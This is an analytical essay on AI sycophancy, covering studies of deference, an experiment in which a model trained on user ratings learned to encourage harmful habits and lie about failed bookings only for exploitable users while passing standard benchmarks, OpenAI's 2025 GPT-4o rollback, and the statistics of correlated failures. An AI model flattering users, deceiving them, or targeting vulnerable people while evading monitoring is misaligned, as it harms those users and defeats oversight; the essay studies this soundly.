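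In one test, each question followed a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who usually gets things wrong. Yao and colleagues compared base models with the released models built from them on ten such contrasts between claims, and the direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases. This deference comes from pre-training, which happens before anyone rates the model's answers.

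In the other test, the model answered first and the user then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the released models gave up their answers 6% to 52% of the time. When the user named a different answer after the model had replied, the trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

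Counting changed answers can hide how much a claim influences a model. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it favoured its own answer over the claimed one, and the push, which is how much the claim reduced that lead. The answer changes to the claimed one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not of a model with a lead of 3, although the claim influenced both equally. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. Trained models can therefore look more independent on single questions while the user's opinion influences them just as much.

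The tendency to give in to an objection was already there after supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency grew at every stage, while in the Tülu-3 family it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it.

Blank and colleagues locate the rise at the preference stage in OLMo-3, but they too found a slight fall in Tülu-3. When they retrained Tülu-3 from the same starting point on answers from the large and the tiny Qwen model, the rate more than doubled. Preference training can evidently strengthen or weaken the habit, depending on the data. Both studies used mainly models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions, so their results may not apply to a large assistant giving open-ended advice.

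Replacing human raters with AI graders does not reliably remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, the team trained one copy of a small model to score well on it and another to score well on its opposite. The copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for the others. The difference is small, and training on 20 randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

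A company that stopped using thumbs ratings would therefore remove only one of several ways a rewarded habit can enter its model. OpenAI suspected that these ratings had weakened other reward signals in its April 2025 update.

### An experiment with exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a harmful habit in a model's weights need not show up equally in everyone's conversations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on ratings from simulated users.

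Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, the kind of data that thumbs buttons provide.

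They used four kinds of task:

| Task | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks and so make the action more likely |
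| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that harmful answers could get high ratings from them. The starting model behaved properly almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a fictional pharmacist with a gambling habit for her plan to sell medicine taken from her pharmacy.

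The researchers thought it unrealistic that everyone seeking help would reward encouragement to harm themselves, so for therapy conversations they mixed exploitable users with others who rated good advice highly. Each user came with a short background description in the style of an assistant's memory. The descriptions implied that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

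Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in exploitable users even when these users were only 2% of the total, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable share shrank. When the researchers gave one trained model two nearly identical requests that differed only in the user's character traits, it encouraged harmful behaviour in one case and gave sensible advice in the other.

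The formula for the best policy helps explain how 2% can be enough, because it applies separately to each input *x*, and the user's description is part of *x*. Suppose encouragement earns one point more than good advice from an exploitable user and one point less from anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would score 0.96 points less per conversation on average than one that always gave good advice, and a model that encouraged only the exploitable 2% would score 0.02 more. That gain is tiny, but no other policy scores higher, so training that keeps raising the score can produce that policy.

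The model could identify exploitable users even when their descriptions did not call them gullible. In further tests, half of the users were exploitable. When the descriptions differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Without any description, it could tell the groups apart by how users wrote, though it needed a second exchange when the difference was subtle. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

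Standard tests mostly did not detect this. The researchers ran a benchmark for toxic language and two for sycophancy, one that adds the user's opinion to quiz questions and one that asks for feedback on work the user claims to like or to have written. Training often left the scores unchanged even when all the simulated users were exploitable. For therapy talk with 2% exploitable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original, so anyone who monitors a model by its average scores could miss the problem.

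Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In booking help, though, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but started steering users away from booking at all.

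### How far the experiment carries

The experiment shows that ratings can produce selective harm, but not how often they do in a real product. The users were simulated, the model was small, and some situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. The 2% result comes only from therapy talk. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are still far smaller than the main commercial assistants.

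Their defence of the simulated ratings is reasonable. If 2% of users is enough, the ratings do not have to resemble those of typical users. A small group only has to reward harmful answers and be distinguishable by something in its messages or memory. However, a company also trains on other reward signals, which could make encouragement earn less reward overall, even with exploitable users. In the experiment, the user's rating was the only reward, and mixing in safety data only partly imitates a company's full training.

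### Memory and the user's own context

Later researchers tested commercial models by giving them information about their users. They did not train the models on ratings, so these studies show how already trained models respond to personal context, but not what caused those responses.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without each student's history. When the models received a summary of the user, like the profile an assistant's memory might hold, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. Explanations of political topics moved towards a student's views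 only when the model could infer those views from the history. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written from the point of view of invented people to invite inappropriate agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was 2.4 to 3.5 points.

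Even without a user profile, the models responded differently depending on how users wrote. They agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A user who says nobody will change his mind about his medicine may therefore be more likely to get the model's agreement than one who asks about the risks, although the first user probably needs the warning more.

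It is less clear that memory makes assistants single out particular kinds of people. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, found a shift towards deferential and agreeable wording across users with different backgrounds and interests. That looks more like a general side effect of memory than targeting of a vulnerable few, though a model could become somewhat more agreeable with everyone and much more so with some.

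The content of the memory also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store past conversations and feed parts of them into later ones. In one of them, Zep, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the stored conversation showed the assistant pushing back. A user who had withdrawn a mistaken claim also left a strong correction in memory. If the man's assistant once told him to call his prescriber, that exchange may make a blessing less likely next month, while an earlier blessing may make another more likely.

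### A uniform rule and a doctor who adjusts to each patient

All users of one model version share the same rule, but it can produce different behaviour for each of them. An update that rewards agreement also changes how the model responds to differences in users' memories, settings and requests, so some users may get much more flattery, others slightly more, and others no more than before.

Doctors also adjust to each patient, and they should. A good doctor speaks differently to a frightened patient than to a sceptical one, and may repeat a warning to someone who tends to ignore advice. But doctors can also adjust for bad reasons. In the European consultations, they prescribed antibiotics far more often to patients who they thought wanted them, so AI is not alone in tailoring answers to win approval.

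Each doctor adjusts to patients in her own way. If one doctor tells trusting patients whatever they want to hear, a trusting patient who moves to another practice may meet a doctor who takes extra care with such people. But users who give the same impression to one assistant get answers from the same rule, and a user who opens a new conversation brings the same memory and much the same way of writing.

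One assistant can also mislead far more people than one doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people are exploitable in the way the experiment assumed. A doctor with 2,000 patients who misled all the exploitable ones would mislead 40 people. An assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users that had learned the same habit could mislead 24 million, while the other 98% got sound advice and had no reason to complain.

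## How fast does such a habit reach everyone, and how fast can it be withdrawn?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within five days. The public record of this release is unusually detailed. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) then interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

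### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH combined several changes, which OpenAI said included better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

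Several changes that seem harmless when tested separately can cause harm together. In the earlier example of the man who had stopped his medicine, the answer that praised him scored higher than the one that gave sound advice once ratings made up more than 0.6 of the total reward. Suppose ratings start at 0.5 and three changes each effectively add 0.05. An engineer who tests any one of them sees a share of 0.55, where the advice scores 0.635 and the praise 0.585. With all three, the share is 0.65, and the praise scores 0.655 and the advice 0.605. These numbers are invented, and a change to memory would act less directly than a change in the ratings' share, but a threshold like this would explain why the separate tests found no problem.

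The two accounts differ on how much user ratings were to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH attributed the problem to one cause, too much weight in training on the conversations users liked. In its public post, OpenAI named ratings as one likely contributor among several.

Users' approval was part of the reward in training, and it was also what the A/B test measured. A habit that wins approval in training will tend to win the A/B test too, so the test could not act as an independent check on that habit. A hospital would have the same problem if it paid doctors by satisfaction score and then used the same scores to look for over-prescribing.

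Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. It said some testers were more concerned about tone and style, though others felt that the behaviour was slightly off.

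OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The decision-makers therefore had good numbers for the model and only an impression that something was wrong. They launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

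### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The company had expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Staff watched early use for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

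System prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Sunday-night prompt change was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the old weights.

If the release and the rollback each took about a day to reach everyone, the total exposure was roughly equivalent to ChatGPT's whole audience using the released version for four days.

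When a few doctors take up a new habit, colleagues, patients and researchers may have years to see how it turns out. HH had no early adopters apart from its test group, and it went from a small number of users to everyone in two days. The company's account omits the size of the test group and the length of the trial. The company concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how the model was doing on sycophancy. Staff monitored use closely only after the release was complete.

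OpenAI said afterwards that it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users could try a model and give direct feedback. That would restore something like an early-adopter stage. It would probably catch flattery as crude as HH's, since the company's most vocal users hated it. But the volunteers may include few people who are unwell or have started to rely on the assistant for personal decisions, so the phase could easily miss a habit that harms only those people.

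### The same habit in a profession

To compare HH with a habit that spreads from person to person, suppose that 1% of a profession's practitioners have the habit at the start and that others pick it up from them. Let *s* be the share who have it. A common model of spread by imitation is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s\,(1-s)$$

The habit grows through contact between practitioners who have it and practitioners who do not. Growth is slow at first because there are few people to copy, fastest when half the profession has the habit, and slow again when few are left to convert. The result is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

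$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-kt}}$$

If the habit takes ten years to reach half the profession, the growth rate *k* is ln(99)/10, or about 0.46 a year. The habit then reaches 99% of the profession in year 20.

To compare the harm, add up the share over time. A total of one year means as much exposure as if every practitioner had had the habit for one year. By year *t* the total is

$$A(t) = \int_0^t s(u)\,du = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-s(t)}$$

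| Year | Practitioners with the habit | Exposure so far, in time for the whole profession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none |
| 5 | 9% | 2 months |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 years |
| 15 | 91% | 5.2 years |
| 20 | 99% | 10 years |

HH's four days fall very early on this curve. The profession takes about 11 months to build up four days' worth of exposure, and at that point only 1.5% of its members have the habit.

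The curve is an illustration and does not describe any real profession. It assumes the habit reaches half the profession in ten years, which is faster than the changes in heart treatment and college grading described earlier, and a real habit may stall partway. The exposure is also proportional to the time assumed. If the habit took 20 years to reach half the profession, the total exposure by then would be about three years, and if it took five, about nine months.

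### Does quick withdrawal make up for quick spread?

For a single model, exposure is the time the fault goes unnoticed plus the time it takes to remove. HH went unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, for about three days, and removing it took another day. The profession in the example accumulates 1.5 years of exposure by year ten, so a faulty model would have to run for that long to do as badly. By this measure, the quick withdrawal in April 2025 made up for the quick spread many times over.

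A profession also needs time to drop a habit. If everyone recognised the fault in year ten and the share of practitioners with the habit fell along the same curve in reverse, the decline would take another ten years and add 1.5 years' worth of exposure. An authority can make the decline much shorter by imposing a limit, as hospitals and states did with opioids, but a company that controls a model's weights can nearly always act faster.

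The single model comes out ahead in this calculation only because people noticed HH within days. HH was absurd, and users mocked it publicly. A subtler habit would reach everyone just as fast, and the whole audience would be exposed to it for every day it went undetected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the version the company restored as too flattering as well, and it stayed the default until August, which gave it about 30 times HH's exposure.

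A fault that spreads slowly through a profession leaves more time to notice it while few practitioners have it, but people may not use that time. American opioid prescribing, for example, rose for more than a decade before it fell.

Rollback also does nothing for people who have already acted on an answer. If one in 100,000 of the 500 million weekly users asked for support in stopping a psychiatric medicine during those days, that would be 5,000 people. If the update raised the chance that the model would endorse stopping from 10% to 60%, as in the first example, it would have endorsed stopping for 3,000 of them instead of 500. From Tuesday the chance was back to 10% for anyone new who asked, but restoring the weights did not alert the extra 2,500 people that their advice had come from a faulty version.

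These numbers are also invented, but they show why total exposure is an incomplete measure. If someone acts on a wrong answer immediately, the damage happens in the first day or two, before even a fast company has reacted. If a habit does harm only through months of repetition, such as encouraging someone to rely on the assistant for company, four days matter much less and a quick rollback prevents most of the damage.

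### Replacing GPT-4o

Undoing HH took a day because an earlier version was ready. A less flattering model required new training, which took more than three months. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. During training, the company had scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the score as a reward signal. This is close to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

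OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and many users were angry. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* lists complaints that the older models had gone without warning and that GPT-5's personality put many people off. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

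OpenAI also announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", after feedback that it had felt too formal. The announcement, which a user of OpenAI's developer forum quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said the change would reach users within about a day. OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy.

The commercial pressure continued. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and users gained a choice of personalities.

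In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and it did so in February. It said subscribers had asked for the model back because they needed time to move work such as creative ideation to a newer one, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to an OpenAI help page, business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, and old conversations moved automatically to newer models.

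Demand for GPT-4o continued after its retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

OpenAI took about six months to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT after its first attempt, compared with about a day for HH. The technical work was much the same, but users hated HH and some of them loved GPT-4o, so approval pressure sped up the first withdrawal and slowed the second. Doctors meet the same resistance from patients who are used to a prescription, but a doctor can refuse one patient at a time, while OpenAI faced all the disappointed users in the same week.

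### What later tests found

OpenAI's own results all indicate improvement. The last row of the table comes from a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5, main model: 0.052 |
| Sycophantic replies in early A/B tests | GPT-4o | GPT-5, main model: 69% fewer for free users, 75% fewer for paid users |
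| Replies that fell short in sensitive conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025: 65–80% fewer |
| Replies that followed safety policy in long simulated conversations about self-harm | An earlier model: 86% | Newer models: about 99% |

The first two rows call for some caution because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, and the system card leaves open whether the evaluation used the same grader. If it did, some of the gain may come from the model learning what that grader rewards.

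Independent researchers have also found that newer models do better, though by uneven amounts. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or manic ideas, and research assistants pasted in its messages and graded each reply. Over 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, GPT-4o produced three times as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice) per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. The two human graders agreed only moderately.

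Kirgis and colleagues ran the same conversations through the chat interface and the API, which most researchers use because they can automate it. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. When they retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A company can evidently change a model without changing its name, and an outside test may describe a version that users no longer have or never had.

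*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models through the API on a long conversation with Lee, a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human coders, who did not know which model had written which reply, rated risky and protective behaviour from 0 to 3. The original GPT-4o of May 2024 averaged 1.51 for risky behaviour and 0.37 for protective behaviour, while GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 and 2.35.

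In one of the test messages, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, which is almost the same request as the man's in the first example. After the full conversation, GPT-4o recommended consulting the prescriber, but it also accepted Lee's idea that his mood stabilisers dulled his perception of the simulation and suggested that he log what came through without them. A check for only a referral to a doctor would have passed that reply. The researchers collected just one reply to each message, though repeated trials in two cases gave largely consistent answers.

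In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real chat from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models reply at each point. An AI judge found sycophantic behaviour in about 21% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% from the later GPT-4o and about 21% from GPT-5.4, so sycophancy had only returned to its level before GPT-4o. The rates for behaviour that supported delusions were 32.3%, 50.3% and 15.6%, respectively.

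The two studies found opposite effects in long conversations. GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as Lee's conversation went on, but GPT-5.4 supported delusions more often when Moore and colleagues included more of the earlier chat. The models and the conversations differ, so both findings could be right. Moore and colleagues also warn that their test leaves out memory across conversations, so it may understate the problem in real products. They used GPT-5.1, also an OpenAI model, as the judge.

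On ordinary decisions, where no delusion is involved, there may have been no progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave participants more supporting than opposing considerations. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy rose slightly with release date, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason for the contrast is that companies concentrated on the conversations that led to lawsuits and hospital admissions, and put less effort into reducing everyday flattery. The comparison covers many companies' models, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's alone.

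*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, with a simulated user pressing for agreement over five messages. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave way in 27.4% of the scenarios, and rates across the eight models ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. Because 94% of the failures came after the first reply, a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. The rates overstate how often models give way in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a different model fail, kept that one.

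When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios testing whether replies acknowledged what the user was going through, failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without that increase, although the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules. OpenAI could apply a prompt like either of these for all its users overnight, as it did on 27 April 2025. The accuracy-first prompt would make the assistant colder, which users had objected to in GPT-5.

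## What changes when every failure has the same source?

A faulty update reaches all of a model's users at once, while doctors' mistakes are more scattered. Even if doctors and an assistant are equally likely to fail a patient, they can fail very different numbers of patients in a given month.

### How much the number of failures varies

Suppose *N* practitioners each see one similar patient, and each has a chance *p* of failing. Let $X_i$ be 1 if practitioner *i* fails and 0 otherwise. The variance of $X_i$, its average squared distance from its mean, is $p(1-p)$. The correlation *r* between two practitioners' failures is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The covariance of their failures, which measures how much they vary together, is $r\,p(1-p)$.

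The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the *N* variances and the covariances of all *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i X_i\Big) = N\,p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p)$$

The share of practitioners who fail is this total divided by *N*, so its variance is the expression above divided by $N^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]}{N}$$

With *M* fully independent practitioners, the variance of the share would be $p(1-p)/M$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent practitioners would produce the same spread of outcomes:

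$$M = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of strangers would.

If each of 1,000 practitioners has a 5% chance of failing, 50 will fail on average however correlated their failures are, but the spread around 50 depends heavily on that correlation.

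| Correlation, *r* | Effective number | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.7 |
| 0.02 | 48 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 98 |
| 1 | 1 | 218 |

In the first row, the number of failures nearly always lies between 30 and 70. In the last row, the 1,000 practitioners are one policy that gives everyone the same answer. The average is 50 failures, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 95% chance that none do.

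A correlation of 0.02 is too small for anyone to notice in daily work. If one doctor fails, it raises the chance that a particular colleague also fails from 5% to 6.9%. Yet it makes 1,000 doctors equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Adding more doctors barely helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 50. The 0.02 is invented, but the rise in American opioid prescribing suggests that a large profession can have a small effective number when its members hear the same marketing and the same professional advice.

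The effective number measures little besides spread. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that five AI models, each judging answers under two prompts, counted as about 3.5 independent judges rather than ten, but they warn that this does not mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten. They also found that when a small group of judges shares a fault, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's verdicts become less reliable. A profession could likewise have a low average correlation and still contain a cohort of doctors who all learned the same mistake.

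### Why random answers do not make users independent

If we knew that a policy failed in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 50 failures, with a standard deviation of 6.9, the same as for 1,000 independent doctors with that failure rate. But nobody knows the policy's failure rate before its release, and that uncertainty is common to all its users.

Suppose an update has a 95% chance of leaving the assistant as it was, giving the man who has stopped his medicine a blessing in 10% of conversations, and a 5% chance of raising that to 60%. Taken together, the chance of a blessing is 12.5%. The correlation between two users' outcomes is the variance of the policy's failure rate *P* divided by the variance of a single outcome:

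$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.0119}{0.1094} \approx 0.11$$

A thousand conversations then count as about nine independent doctors, and so do 1.2 billion, because the equivalent number of doctors is already close to its ceiling of 1/*r*. Random sampling makes individual answers differ but barely reduces the risk that the update itself is bad.

The patients of a single doctor also share a source of failure. In the emergency department that Hoppe and colleagues studied, doctors' prescribing rates differed far more than chance would explain. A rough estimate from the unadjusted figures puts the correlation between two back-pain patients of the same doctor at 0.17, so the 41 or so patients each doctor saw count as about five independent patients. But a doctor's habits affect only that doctor's own patients.

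### When the spread itself does harm

Correlation between failures does not change the average harm. Someone who asks for advice once has a 5% chance of a bad answer, whether the adviser is one of 1,000 independent doctors or a single AI model used by everyone. If harms add up, so that 1,000 injured people are exactly 20 times as bad as 50, then the two arrangements do equal damage over many years, and the model's correlated failures are no reason to prefer doctors.

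The spread in the number of failures matters when help is limited. If each failure sends one person to a crisis team that can take 100 extra patients a month, the team would practically never run out of room with independent practitioners, since 100 is more than seven standard deviations above the average. With one policy, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 people arrive and 900 are turned away. The average number of failures is 50 in both cases, but the average number of people without care rises from almost zero to 45.

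The spread also matters when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Harm from a rumour can grow this way, because each believer makes it more convincing to others. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, average harm is proportional to the square of the mean number affected plus the variance. For independent practitioners, that sum is 2,500 + 47.5, or about 2,550. At a correlation of 0.02, it is about 3,500. For one policy, it is 5% of 1,000², or 50,000, about 20 times as high as for independent practitioners.

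When recovery depends on the survivors, irreversible losses are worse if they happen all at once. A crop disease that kills 5% of the plants each year leaves 36% alive after 20 years if nobody replants. A disease with a 5% chance each year of killing every plant also leaves 36% alive on average, but that average combines a 36% chance that all the plants survive with a 64% chance that none do. Farmers facing the first disease can replant from the surviving plants. Similarly, if 50 of 1,000 doctors adopt a dangerous treatment, the other 950 can treat the injured and train the next generation, but if the whole profession has forgotten the safer treatment, doctors have to rediscover it.

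Some expected costs are lower when every failure has the same source. A public inquiry into a scandal may cost much the same whether 50 people or 1,000 were hurt. With 1,000 independent practitioners, at least one failure is practically certain, so there would almost always be cause for an inquiry, while a single policy would give cause for one only 5% of the time.

For approval-winning habits, the average amount of harm probably matters more, most of the time, than whether the failures happen together. A person who quits a job because an assistant praised a bad business plan suffers much the same loss whether or not others did it too. One exception would be an update that made a model more flattering and led many people to stop psychiatric treatment in the same week, because hospitals and crisis lines would have to cope with all of them at once.

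### Second opinions

People can protect themselves from one bad adviser by asking another. Suppose that each adviser has a 20% chance of endorsing a bad plan, and that the man with the medicine will go ahead only if three advisers all endorse his. If they are independent, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If he instead asks one policy three times, the chance can be anything up to 20%, depending on why the policy endorses bad plans at all:

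- If the policy endorses every such plan in one conversation out of five, three new conversations are as good as three independent advisers, and the chance is 0.8%.
- If it always endorses one such plan in five and never endorses the others, asking again is useless and the chance is 20%.
- If it endorses a third of such plans 60% of the time and never endorses the rest, the chance is 7.2%.

The man can't tell which of these policies he is using from three replies that all say yes.

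Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from one source. Suppose half of all plans are good, and every adviser endorses all the good plans and a fifth of the bad ones. A plan with one endorsement has an 83% chance of being good, and three independent endorsements raise that to 99%. Three endorsements from a model that always gives the same answer leave it at 83%, though the person asking may feel much surer than after the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same weakness across different models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

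A small correlation between doctors hardly affects second opinions. With *r* at 0.02, 1,000 doctors count as only 48 independent ones, but three still count as 2.9. Doctors who work side by side may be more alike than that, as Molitor's cardiologists were after a year in a new region, so a second opinion from another hospital is probably worth more than one from the same hospital.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several organisations each train a model to make the same yes-or-no decision. If a model makes the wrong decision about someone because of random choices during training, organisations that train again on the same data with different random choices may get models that make different mistakes. But if the mistake happens because nobody like that person was in the data, every model trained on that data is likely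 to fail in the same way.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a rare condition that makes a common drug dangerous, and three companies train their models on the same 1,000 patient records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records belongs to someone with the condition, which would leave all three models without an example of it. If each company has its own 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets lack such a patient falls to 5%. Training all three models on the pooled 3,000 records would also bring the chance down to 5%, and would make each model more reliable by itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, making joint failure rarer requires more data, whatever training method the developers use, and that the amount grows in proportion to the logarithm of the improvement.

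### Asking until someone says yes

The man may want someone to agree with his plan rather than check it. If he keeps asking until an adviser says yes, independent advisers make approval easier to get, because he needs only one of them to be lenient. If each has a 20% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

With three advisers who each endorse a bad plan 20% of the time, the effect of independence depends on how he uses their answers:

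| When he goes ahead | Three independent advisers | One policy that always gives him the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only if all three endorse the plan | 0.8% | 20% |
| If at least two endorse it | 10.4% | 20% |
| If at least one endorses it | 48.8% | 20% |

Having many independent practitioners protects people who are looking for reasons to stop, but it also lets people who want permission keep asking until someone gives it. Patients who want a particular prescription have long gone from one doctor to the next, and a few obliging doctors are enough for them to get it. A single AI model that firmly refused such requests would refuse all of these patients.

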